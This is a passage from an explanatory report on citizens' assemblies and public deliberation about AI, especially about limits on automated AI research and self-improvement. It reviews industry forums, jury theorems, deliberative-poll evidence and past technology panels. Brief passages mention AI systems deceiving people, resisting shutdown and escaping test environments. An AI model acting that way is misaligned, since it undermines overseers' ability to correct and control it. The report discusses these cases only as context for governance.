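Meta has run further forums since. In one, for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed privacy and user controls. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in the Industry-Wide Forum, where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance.

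According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as having the agent ask for approval before completing an action. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a survey of more than a thousand people that informed the forum. About eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before acting on high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if it works more slowly.

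In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public input on AI, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and then trained a model on the answers. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. The experiment, known as Collective Constitutional AI, was closer to a large online vote than to a citizens' assembly, since participants voted on one another's statements but did not meet to discuss them. It is nonetheless the clearest case of a developer using public input to train a working model.

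Anthropic did not regularly give the public a say in its decisions. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes for AI, among other things, but this was research into their views and gave them no say over a decision. Some participants at a workshop described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* worried about how much power such an interviewer has, since it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers.

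The other companies have not committed to much either. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input, but Landemore, who advised that program, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. After the Industry-Wide Forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities, and a Meta vice president praised the collaboration. Neither mentioned any changes their company would make. Stanford did plan a second forum for 2026 with more partners.

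Landemore wants Meta to turn its forums into a standing institution. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) also concludes that voluntary experiments are not enough, despite being associate director of the lab that runs them.

### Panels on public policy

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's consumer AI act for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in housing and employment, but not generative AI. Participants discussed the legal duties of developers, but only those toward consumers.

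Residents of French-speaking Switzerland had a much broader remit. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people spent four days in November 2025 working out 20 proposals. The center, part of the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, organized the assembly and funded it with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. It sent invitations to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered its questionnaire, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and the center drew the members from these 177.

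The members came closer to addressing automated research than any other panel. In the preamble to their report, they write that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they also ask for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

But none of their 20 proposals would make this a rule. The proposals include a federal AI office, retraining for people who lose their jobs, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force on cybercrime. One would provide lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL, the host, as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but a host's interest in the result is always a reason for some care.

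Members chose the five main issues themselves, and the pace of AI research was not among them. They may have cared more about jobs and fraud, but in the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The opening presentation explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland was doing about it. If no expert tells members that AI systems now write most of a leading developer's code, they are unlikely to propose a limit on such automation. An assembly with an open question about "AI" could easily finish without discussing automated research.

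On average, the Swiss members also reported viewing AI more favorably at the end. There was no control group, so this is weaker evidence than Meta's result. Taken with the preamble, it suggests that people can come to view a technology more favorably and still want to restrict its autonomy.

In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to advise on how local government should use AI. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, about 25 hours each. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they considered bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centers, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can change how it uses AI in the services it runs, but it has no control over how anyone develops AI.

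Other panels have been further from the subject. Panels in Britain in 2023 and Belgium in 2024 considered AI in general. About 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on responsible digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). A South Korean assembly mentioned at the Cooperative AI workshop deliberated on climate policy, not AI. Its 50 members came from a district of Seoul, and AI helped to sort and summarize the comments that other citizens sent them.

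| Exercise | Main subject | Closest point to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | How chatbots should behave | Remote: it concerned a finished product |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Principles for a model | Some: a principle could apply to a model doing research |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, 2025 | Algorithms that judge consumers | Remote: it covered developers' duties to consumers |
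| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Agents acting for users | Some: when an agent must ask for approval |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | AI in society | Closest: a general call to limit AI's autonomy |
| Snohomish County assembly | Local government's use of AI | Remote: it concerned public services |

### The missing assembly

No public deliberation on RSI, or on AI that builds AI, is known. One may have gone unnoticed, but the people most likely to know of such an assembly are still asking for one. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. The assembly would be independent of both AI developers and national governments. The essay came out in September, less than two weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

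Organizers elsewhere were also at an early stage. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, was still designing its toolkit that month. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* describes a one-day stakeholder meeting that recommended holding an assembly. DemocracyNext argues for sortition in decisions about AI on its *AI governance* page but says it has no active project on the subject.

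The only evidence about what an assembly would decide is indirect. Its most consistent pattern is that people would permit AI under certain conditions. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum would accept riskier agents with safeguards, the Swiss members wanted AI as a servant, and voters preferred standards to either a ban or no restrictions. An assembly would probably also allow automated AI research under conditions, but that is only a guess, and it leaves open the hard question of which conditions.

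The preference for agents that ask first is harder to apply to AI research. A user can see a pair of shoes and their price before approving a shopping agent's purchase. But a person asked to approve an AI system's change to the code that trains its successor may not understand the change, and may have hundreds more waiting. Approval would then be either very slow or a formality. Members might respond by requiring approval only for the largest training runs, or by requiring that people be able to understand whatever they approve, which would be a much stricter rule. The forums on consumer agents did not have to choose between these rules.

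Consumers can also usually decline to use an AI agent and, for example, book their own flights. Those who do use one get most of the benefit along with most of the risk. But nobody can opt out of the consequences if a developer loses control of a system that is building its own successors. People might reasonably be stricter about a danger that others impose on them than about one they choose, so participants' tolerance for risky agents may not extend to automating AI research.

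It is also unclear which way deliberation would move opinion. Learning about chatbots and public services made people friendlier to AI, but in Bryson Gillette's survey, the people who knew most about AI's current abilities were the most worried. The survey included a quiz on those abilities, and 75% of high scorers, compared with 52% of low scorers, thought that systems improving beyond human intervention were a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. This is a correlation, and the quiz may explain part of it, since respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. Even so, it suggests that what people learn matters. A briefing on how AI helps to place refugees and one on models that resist shutdown could well push the same group in opposite directions.

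The forums provide even less evidence about how people weigh the harms of delay. None of them asked participants how long they would hold back AI progress to make a catastrophe less likely. The closest evidence is the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that most people would accept a slower agent if it asked before acting. But waiting a few extra minutes for an agent is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing research, which could delay a cure until it is too late for some patients.

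## Can randomly chosen people judge a technical question well?

Nobody can tell from the existing forums what an assembly on automated AI research would decide. Testing whether it would decide well is even harder, because that takes several abilities. Members would have to learn facts, such as how evaluators measure a model's skill at research. They would have to reason consistently from their own values, so that someone who cares most about earlier cures doesn't vote for a delay that brings no benefit. They might also have to forecast something without precedent, such as whether people could keep control of AI systems that build their own successors.

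### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance, *p*, of choosing correctly. The votes are independent, so learning that one member is right tells you nothing about the others. If the number of members, *n*, is odd, the chance that the majority is right is:

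*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* members are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. If three members are each right 55% of the time, the sum has two terms, 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 and 0.55³, which add up to about 57%.

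Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 members vote independently between two answers and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 members, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each member is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding members makes the majority even less likely to be right. We can't tell from the theorem whether citizens would be right more or less than half the time on an unfamiliar technical question.

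The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a test predicts a model's usefulness in AI research. There may be no correct answer to how many weeks of delay a small cut in risk is worth, and in that case a vote measures only what the group wants.

The bigger problem for mini-publics is that their members' judgments are not independent. Members read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses, so they tend to be right or wrong together, even if they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such shared influences usually reinforce errors.

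Suppose three briefings in four are sound, and a sound briefing gives each member a 60% chance of being right. The fourth leaves out something crucial, which lowers that chance to 40%. Each member is still right 55% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 members is right only about 74% of the time, and no group of any size can do better than 75%. Adding members makes the group more likely to reach the answer its briefing favors, even when that answer is wrong.

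Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with more realistic premises, in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones. They argue that this makes education and deliberation important again, since they hardly matter in Condorcet's version. In the example above, the ceiling would rise from 75% to 90% if nine in ten briefings were sound, while recruiting 900 more members would add about one percentage point. So organizers with a limited budget should probably spend it on better evidence once they have about a hundred members.

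### Does diversity beat ability?

A more recent argument does not assume that people vote independently. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of capable problem-solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals. They argued that this happens because the best performers in a large pool tend to be alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

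The "problem-solvers" were simple search procedures in a computer simulation. The simulation had 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value. Each solver consisted of three different numbers from 1 to 20, such as 4, 12 and 13. It checked the points that many steps ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three jumps helped. From the 6,840 possible solvers, Hong and Page compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Each team searched together, and the random team found higher values. Hong and Page also stated a theorem to explain why.

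Landemore, who has since called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI, turned this result into an argument for sortition. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2013) imagines three French legislators choosing a city for a pilot program. The first proposes Marseille, the second prefers Paris, and the third suggests Grenoble for its moderate size. The first then realizes that Caen, which none of them would have started with, is better still. Landemore argues that a lottery is the best way to get a variety of perspectives, since nobody knows in advance which ones a problem will need.

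The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both the theorem and the simulation. She found that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a small example that helps show why. Four options are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best solver can get from the first option to the second and from the third to the fourth, but gets stuck at the second. A weaker solver can only get from the second to the third. Together they always reach the fourth, while a thousand copies of the best solver would stay stuck at the second.

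The theorem compares groups much like these. Its random group is large enough to include every kind of solver, including the best, while its "high-ability" group contains only copies of the best, so the random group naturally wins. But the members of a committee of leading AI researchers would differ from one another. Thompson points out that ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, as ten copies of an algorithm would.

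Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but rejected diversity as the explanation. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should have done best, but when she built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they all did worse than the median random team. She credits randomness, which often improves search algorithms. This gives little support for choosing citizens by lot, because a random set of jumps around a circle of random numbers has little in common with a random set of people.

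The result also depends on assigning random values to the options. In real problems, similar options usually have similar values, so knowing one helps in judging the next. When simulations include this pattern, teams of the best performers do better, although giving the solvers a wider range of methods can return the advantage to diverse teams. Defenders of Hong and Page have replied to Thompson, mainly about the simulation. But a later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability and that these models cannot reliably show when.

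Landemore acknowledged that the argument is purely *a priori*. It also assumes an "oracle", some person, machine or intuition that reveals how good each proposal is. The legislators have one, since they all recognize that Caen is better as soon as someone names it. Members of an assembly considering a 90-day wait between models have no oracle, so they could agree on every detail of the rule and still have no way to tell whether it would make a catastrophe less likely.

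These models therefore give no good reason to expect that a hundred citizens would beat a hundred AI researchers on a technical question. They do support a weaker claim, which Romaniega also accepts, that a group can gain from members who notice different things. That may be enough for a mini-public, because its members can question the researchers and don't have to outperform them.

### What people learn, and how their opinions change

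Experiments provide better evidence than the models. One of the largest was America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019. The polling center NORC recruited 523 registered voters from around the country, who spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 with trained moderators and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without any briefing or discussion.

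*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reported large changes in opinion on some proposals. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for continuing DACA, which protects people who arrived illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats shifted by as much as 40 percentage points on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's views hardly changed. The parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. The gap did not close on a Green New Deal or on expanding oil and gas production.

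Participants also gained knowledge, as people have in many other deliberative exercises. Discussion seems to matter as well as reading. In earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the two separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

That is good evidence that ordinary people can learn about complicated policies and reconsider views tied to their party. It is weaker evidence that their new opinions were better, because there are no agreed correct answers on immigration policy to check them against. James Fishkin also helped evaluate a method he had designed himself, though the control group makes it hard to attribute the changes to enthusiasm.

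Opinions on automated AI research would probably change even more easily than opinions on immigration. Few people have spent years defending a position on automating research, and people who know less at the start tend to change their minds more. This openness is useful in a mini-public, but it also means an unbalanced briefing could do more damage.

### Opinions that fade

The changes in Dallas did not appear to last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months later and combined the answers on the 26 most divisive proposals into a single score. Participants had moved much of the way back toward their original views, and the effect on their policy opinions, compared with the control group, appeared to have vanished.

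Participants still differed from the control group a year after the event. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and his colleagues think the weekend made participants more politically engaged, and they attribute the difference to that engagement.

They also argue that fading does not undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, members forget the details and go back to their usual friends and news sources. This reply is reasonable for a decision that officials will make soon, but less convincing for a limit on AI research that might stay in force for years. If most members no longer supported the rule a year later, a critic could fairly ask which opinion should count. Having the same members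 or a new group review the rule would at least show whether the case for it still persuaded people who had just heard it.

### Do people change their minds for good reasons?

A group can converge because its members have found a good argument or because they want to get along, and the average opinion won't show which. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by looking at whether people changed places in the ranking from least to most supportive. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before discussion and, listed in the same order, 4, 5, 6 and 7 afterward. Their scores are closer together, which is what mere conformity would look like. If they ended up at 6, 4, 5 and 7 instead, the group would have the same four scores, but the person who was most opposed would now be the second most supportive.

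Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures this reshuffling. Compare every pair of people, and if there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

In the first case, all six pairs keep their order, so τ = 1. In the second, four keep it and two reverse, so τ = (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to two of Meta's online forums, one on the metaverse, with participants from 32 countries, and one on generative AI, held in 2023. Both had randomly assigned control groups. Participants reshuffled more than controls on 97% of the questions in the first forum and 93% in the second, so deliberation did more than pull everyone toward the average. But reshuffling does not prove good reasoning, since people could also change places because they were confused or persuaded by a bad argument.

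In a third event, 617 people at American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. When more of a group's statements supported a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move toward it, and this link was stronger where speakers justified their positions well. Bringing up new information made no comparable difference. Members who had stayed silent on a topic also changed their opinions, though slightly less than those who had spoken.

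This suggests that people respond to reasons and not just to how many others argue for one side. But the third event had no control group, so the link may not be causal. The ratings also counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so a vivid story about a model that escaped its test environment could score well even if the incident was atypical.

### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Members of a Deliberative Poll write questions for the experts together, but they don't produce a joint recommendation. A limit on AI research would need agreed wording, and Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is closer to that task. In each review, 20 to 24 randomly selected people spend four or five days studying one measure on an upcoming state ballot. They read the text and an estimate of its financial effects, then question supporters, opponents and independent experts. They then write a statement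 of the most important facts and the best arguments for and against the measure, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it mails to voters. Oregon tried the process in 2010, and the legislature made it permanent in 2011. Organizers have since run unofficial versions in Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts.

Panels have examined subjects including taxes, hospital staffing, rent control, mandatory minimum sentences and genetically modified foods. So about two dozen strangers can study a technical proposal and agree on a public account of it in less than a week.

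It is harder to establish how good that account is. Researchers have followed 15 of these reviews and asked the panelists to rate the discussion and report how much they learned and whether they changed their minds. Panelists are good judges of whether others treated them with respect, but they may not notice when nobody mentions an important fact. In laboratory experiments, groups often dwell on what everyone knows, overlook what only one member knows, and then choose badly. Review organizers try to prevent this by training panelists, giving them time and bringing in witnesses from both sides, who have a strong incentive to point out what their opponents left out.

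Oregon's panelists also start from a finished proposal, so they only have to work out what it would do and the arguments for and against it, rather than invent a rule themselves. This approach could work better for a specific bill, such as the moratorium on self-improving AI now before California's legislature, than for an open question about how fast AI should advance.

### Polarization and dominance

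Critics have long warned that discussion can make opinions worse. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described group polarization, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking to one another. He gives two main causes. A group that leans toward a ban will hear more arguments for it than against it, and members who want the others' approval will shift their views as the others do. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a group of them could plausibly end up favoring a stricter limit than a balanced view of the evidence would support.

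Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, about half of which reported more polarization after deliberation and half less. The design of the discussion probably explains some of the difference. Deliberative Polls mix people at random, supply arguments on both sides and collect opinions in confidential questionnaires. Moderators also make sure that groups discuss arguments nobody present would have raised. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) reports a large randomized experiment in which discussion persuaded participants without polarizing them.

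The widest test of this design covers 21 Deliberative Polls, in which 5,736 participants met in 372 small groups, giving 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The group's average opinion moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45% of those cases, and on average it moved very slightly toward the middle. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually by a tiny amount.

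In the same data, groups moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time. This suggests that those members did not dominate the outcome, even though men tend to speak longer and interrupt more, and educated people often find it easier to argue in public.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that everyone had an equal say, because it measures opinions and not speaking time or other kinds of influence. In a group discussing automated AI research, for example, people might defer to a confident software engineer because they assume the engineer is an expert. Moderators can limit how long the engineer speaks (the online platform in Goyal's data cuts off each turn after 45 seconds), but they can't control how much the others defer.

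The good results also come mostly from Deliberative Polls, which use confidential questionnaires and never ask members to agree on a recommendation. Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on wording and often vote on it, which brings back some of the social pressure that confidential questionnaires remove. Secret ballots and minority reports should reduce that pressure, but the figures from Deliberative Polls don't show by how much.

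### Values and forecasts

The experiments provide strong evidence that randomly chosen people can learn the facts of an unfamiliar policy, and fairly good, though less direct, evidence that they reason well from their values. They respond to reasons, can abandon a party position, and do not simply drift toward the views of the most advantaged. However, Involve's *The impact of cognitive bias on deliberation* describes research suggesting that deliberation works best on technical issues and worst where participants' values conflict, though careful framing may help. The shifts in Dallas on refugees and immigration, where values weigh heavily, are evidence against the more pessimistic version of this view.

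Forecasting is different. None of these experiments scored participants' predictions about something without precedent, and Landemore's argument explicitly sets prediction aside. Hong and Page do have a separate result about predictions, known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the group's average = members' average squared error − variance of their guesses

Suppose AI systems first build a successor without human work in 2030, and three people had guessed 2028, 2031 and 2034. Their average guess, 2031, is off by one year, so its squared error is 1. The squared errors of the three guesses are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The variance of the guesses is 6, and 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the theorem. The group did better than its typical member because the errors partly canceled out.

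Now suppose a misleading briefing adds six years to every guess. The variance is still 6, but the average squared error is 55, so the group's squared error is 49 and it misses by seven years. The theorem is true in both cases because it is arithmetic, so the members can't use it to work out which case they are in.

Experience can show who makes ordinary forecasts reliably. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and people who misjudge how much a new tax will raise can check their estimate against the receipts. But nobody has seen full recursive self-improvement (RSI) go well or badly, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Specialists lack one too, and they disagree with one another, so an assembly's lack of a track record is no reason to prefer their forecasts without question. It does mean that evidence from Dallas or Oregon can't show that an assembly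 would forecast RSI well.

Limits on automated research depend on such forecasts. Members considering the waiting rule could learn how long evaluators' tests take and decide how much delay a given cut in risk is worth. But choosing 90 days as the right length also requires an estimate of how much the wait would reduce the risk, and members would have to guess or rely on the guess of a witness they trusted.

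Organizers could test part of this cheaply by asking members to predict results due within a few months, such as METR's next time horizon estimate, and comparing their scores with those of specialists. Members who did well would deserve some trust on the near future of AI capabilities. Whether people would keep control of a system far more capable than today's is a different kind of question, and a good score would be little evidence that a member could judge it well.

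## What happened when citizens judged earlier technologies?

Since 1987, mini-publics have judged gene technology, human enhancement, nuclear power and nuclear waste. Most of these cases concerned a single technology that a company or government wanted to use, so they are closer to a decision on automated AI research than the weekend in Dallas was. One government restarted work on two reactors because a panel told it to, while others did very little in response to the verdicts.

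### Gene technology in Denmark

By the mid-1980s, Danes were arguing fiercely about gene technology. Parliament responded in 1986 with a law that effectively banned releasing genetically modified organisms. *Denmark* (Toft, 1996) explains that Parliament also funded an information campaign from 1987 to 1990 because a law could not create public trust by itself.

The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterward, Parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a national research program. The lay panel was only one of several influences, and it may have changed the decision or simply agreed with it. Parliament had already shown caution a year earlier. The committee that examined the program had also received submissions from Denmark's engineering association and the environmental group NOAH, according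 to its report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987).

In 1991 Parliament relaxed Denmark's ban on releasing genetically modified organisms in response to a European directive, probably because a small country can't easily keep a stricter rule than the market it belongs to.

The Danish Board of Technology held more than 20 consensus conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011, according to Participedia, a database of public participation. The board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* documents one from 1995, which asked lay members whether Denmark should allow gene therapy. British organizers had borrowed the method a year earlier. Times Higher Education reported that 16 lay people spent two weekends working out seven questions about plant biotechnology, then debated them for three days in front of an audience and the press.

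### Britain's GM debate

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It commissioned a national debate, called GM Nation?, to reveal the range of public views, "particularly at the grass roots level" (objective quoted in Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*). A steering group of GM supporters, opponents and agnostics oversaw the debate, which cost £500,000, according to the New Statesman (2003).

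The organizers had to fight to double their budget and get more time. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, later told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

Anyone could attend GM Nation's meetings or fill in its questionnaire, so most of the debate was not a mini-public. At the first open meeting, at least 40% of attendees said they represented an organization, according to Spiked (2003). The public returned 36,557 questionnaires over the whole debate. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54% of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances.

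The organizers also set up ten small "narrow but deep" discussion groups to find out whether these volunteers resembled everyone else. They left out people who already knew a lot about the controversy or had taken part in it. According to the Open University, each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the consultation. The organizers concluded that the general population would prefer caution. People wanted demanding conditions that stopped short of a permanent ban: more trials, firm regulation, trustworthy answers about health and the environment, and proof that GM crops would benefit society and not only their producers (quoted in FoodNavigator, *GM Nation?*, 2003).

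An independent evaluation found a similar gap between the volunteers and the wider public. In a survey the evaluators commissioned as soon as the debate ended, only 36% of respondents opposed GM food, while 13% supported it and about two in five did neither, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The questions differed from those in the questionnaire, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the open part of the debate clearly attracted opponents. The evaluators also called the official report "over-hasty and under-resourced", as quoted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

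The official report's best-known finding was that people's attitudes to GM crops hardened as they engaged more with the issue (Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003)). Learning may have turned people against GM crops, but people who already opposed them also had more reason to read about them. Because the debate was open to anyone, its results can't show which explanation is right.

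In March 2004 the government rejected GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one variety of GM maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. The government's decision also followed large field trials of all three crops, so it is hard to say how much the debate influenced it.

### Human enhancement in the United States

In March 2008, the 74 members of the National Citizens' Technology Forum, at six sites from New Hampshire to California, discussed how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science might together enhance people's bodies and minds. The technology for this barely existed at the time. Two universities organized the forum with funding from the National Science Foundation. They asked members to recommend how to manage these technologies, not to approve or reject them.

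*National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how the forum worked. The organizers recruited members through advertisements, not by lot, and paid them $500 each. Members met in person for two weekends, with nine two-hour online sessions in between, and questioned five experts. They also read a 61-page briefing that included fictional scenes from the future, such as one in which a brain chip feeds information to its owner overnight. Scientists had checked the scenes for technical plausibility, and staff from the Danish Board of Technology and an American research center had reviewed the briefing for balance.

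All six panels worried about whether regulation would work. Some wanted a new agency, and others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration. Five of the six put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people, and five wanted careful monitoring and international safety standards. Five also wanted public and private investment to continue.

Individual opinions changed considerably. The share of members with no opinion on whether the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 55% to 3%. The share who expected more benefit than risk doubled from 23% to 46%, but the share who expected more risk rose from 6% to 28%, so the ratio of optimists to pessimists fell from almost four to one to less than two to one. Nearly everyone (98%) remained hopeful about the technologies, while the share who were worried rose from 65% to 80%. Of five imaginary enhancements, members ended up supporting only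 an implant that detects diseases early.

The organizers measured these changes themselves, and the members were not representative of Americans. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of the population. Still, hope and worry could rise or persist together in the same people. A single question about whether people are "for" or "against" a technology would not show this.

No authority had to respond to the forum. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* reports that it had no formal or direct link to policymakers' decisions, although recruiters had told members that its purpose was to advise policymakers. Members came away more confident that they could discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes.

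### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In 2016 a royal commission recommended that South Australia import, store and dispose of other countries' high-level nuclear waste as a business. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes the three-stage consultation that the state government then ran. A citizens' jury of 50 people decided which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions around the state. A second jury of about 350 people then considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

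The second jury met for six days over three weekends. It heard from experts on the environment, economics, safety and the nuclear industry, and from Aboriginal and community representatives, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of its members rejected the plan "under any circumstances". The jury's 50-page report raised concerns about the plan's economics, safety, trust and a lack of consent, particularly among Aboriginal people (The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016)).

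World Nuclear News, an outlet of the nuclear industry's trade association, objected that the jury was not really random because its members had opted in. The outlet has an obvious interest, but the objection is fair. Every mini-public depends on volunteers to some degree, but self-selection matters most on a subject like nuclear waste, where one side may be much keener to attend.

The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, had not promised to accept the verdict. At first he said the debate was not over and all views had to be considered. The government also floated a referendum but lacked the upper-house votes to hold one, according to a Greens critic quoted in *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?* on the activist site Linksunten Indymedia. Meanwhile, the opposition party had withdrawn its support. The next year Weatherill called the plan "dead", the same site reported.

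The jury got its way partly because the opposition Liberals also withdrew their support for the plan. The head of the state's main business group said that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". If the Liberals had kept supporting the plan, Weatherill might well have carried on.

### South Korea's half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after pledging to phase out nuclear power. Two reactors near the city of Ulsan, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, were already about 30% complete. His government set up a commission to ask a random group of citizens whether the country should finish them. The government said beforehand that it would accept their answer, according to *South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants* (2017).

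The company building the reactors suspended work for three months while the commission did its job, and expected the delay to cost about $88 million (World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

According to Participedia, the commission invited 500 of the 5,981 people who were willing to take part, and 478 came to the orientation in September. The commission mailed them a 70-page sourcebook in four chapters. It wrote the first two, on the process and on the science and history of nuclear power, and supporters and opponents of the reactors wrote one each. After a final three-day meeting in October, 471 people voted, so hardly anyone had dropped out.

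The citizens voted to finish the two partly built Shin-Kori reactors by 59.5% to 40.5%. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that many members in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds. A majority also wanted the country to scale down nuclear power (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). These views are compatible, since someone can want fewer reactors in the long run and still not want to waste two that are already under construction.

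Moon accepted the result within days and asked those who had voted for his pledge to do the same (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*). The process was obviously useful to him politically, since it let him drop an awkward promise without taking all the blame. Huang, Chen and Park (2021), in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*, compare this political use with Taiwan's experience. However, the verdict went against Moon's stated position, which is some evidence that his government did not control it.

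The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticized the process for giving members too little time and people living near the plant too little weight. A national sample includes hardly any of these residents, although they bear most of the risk.

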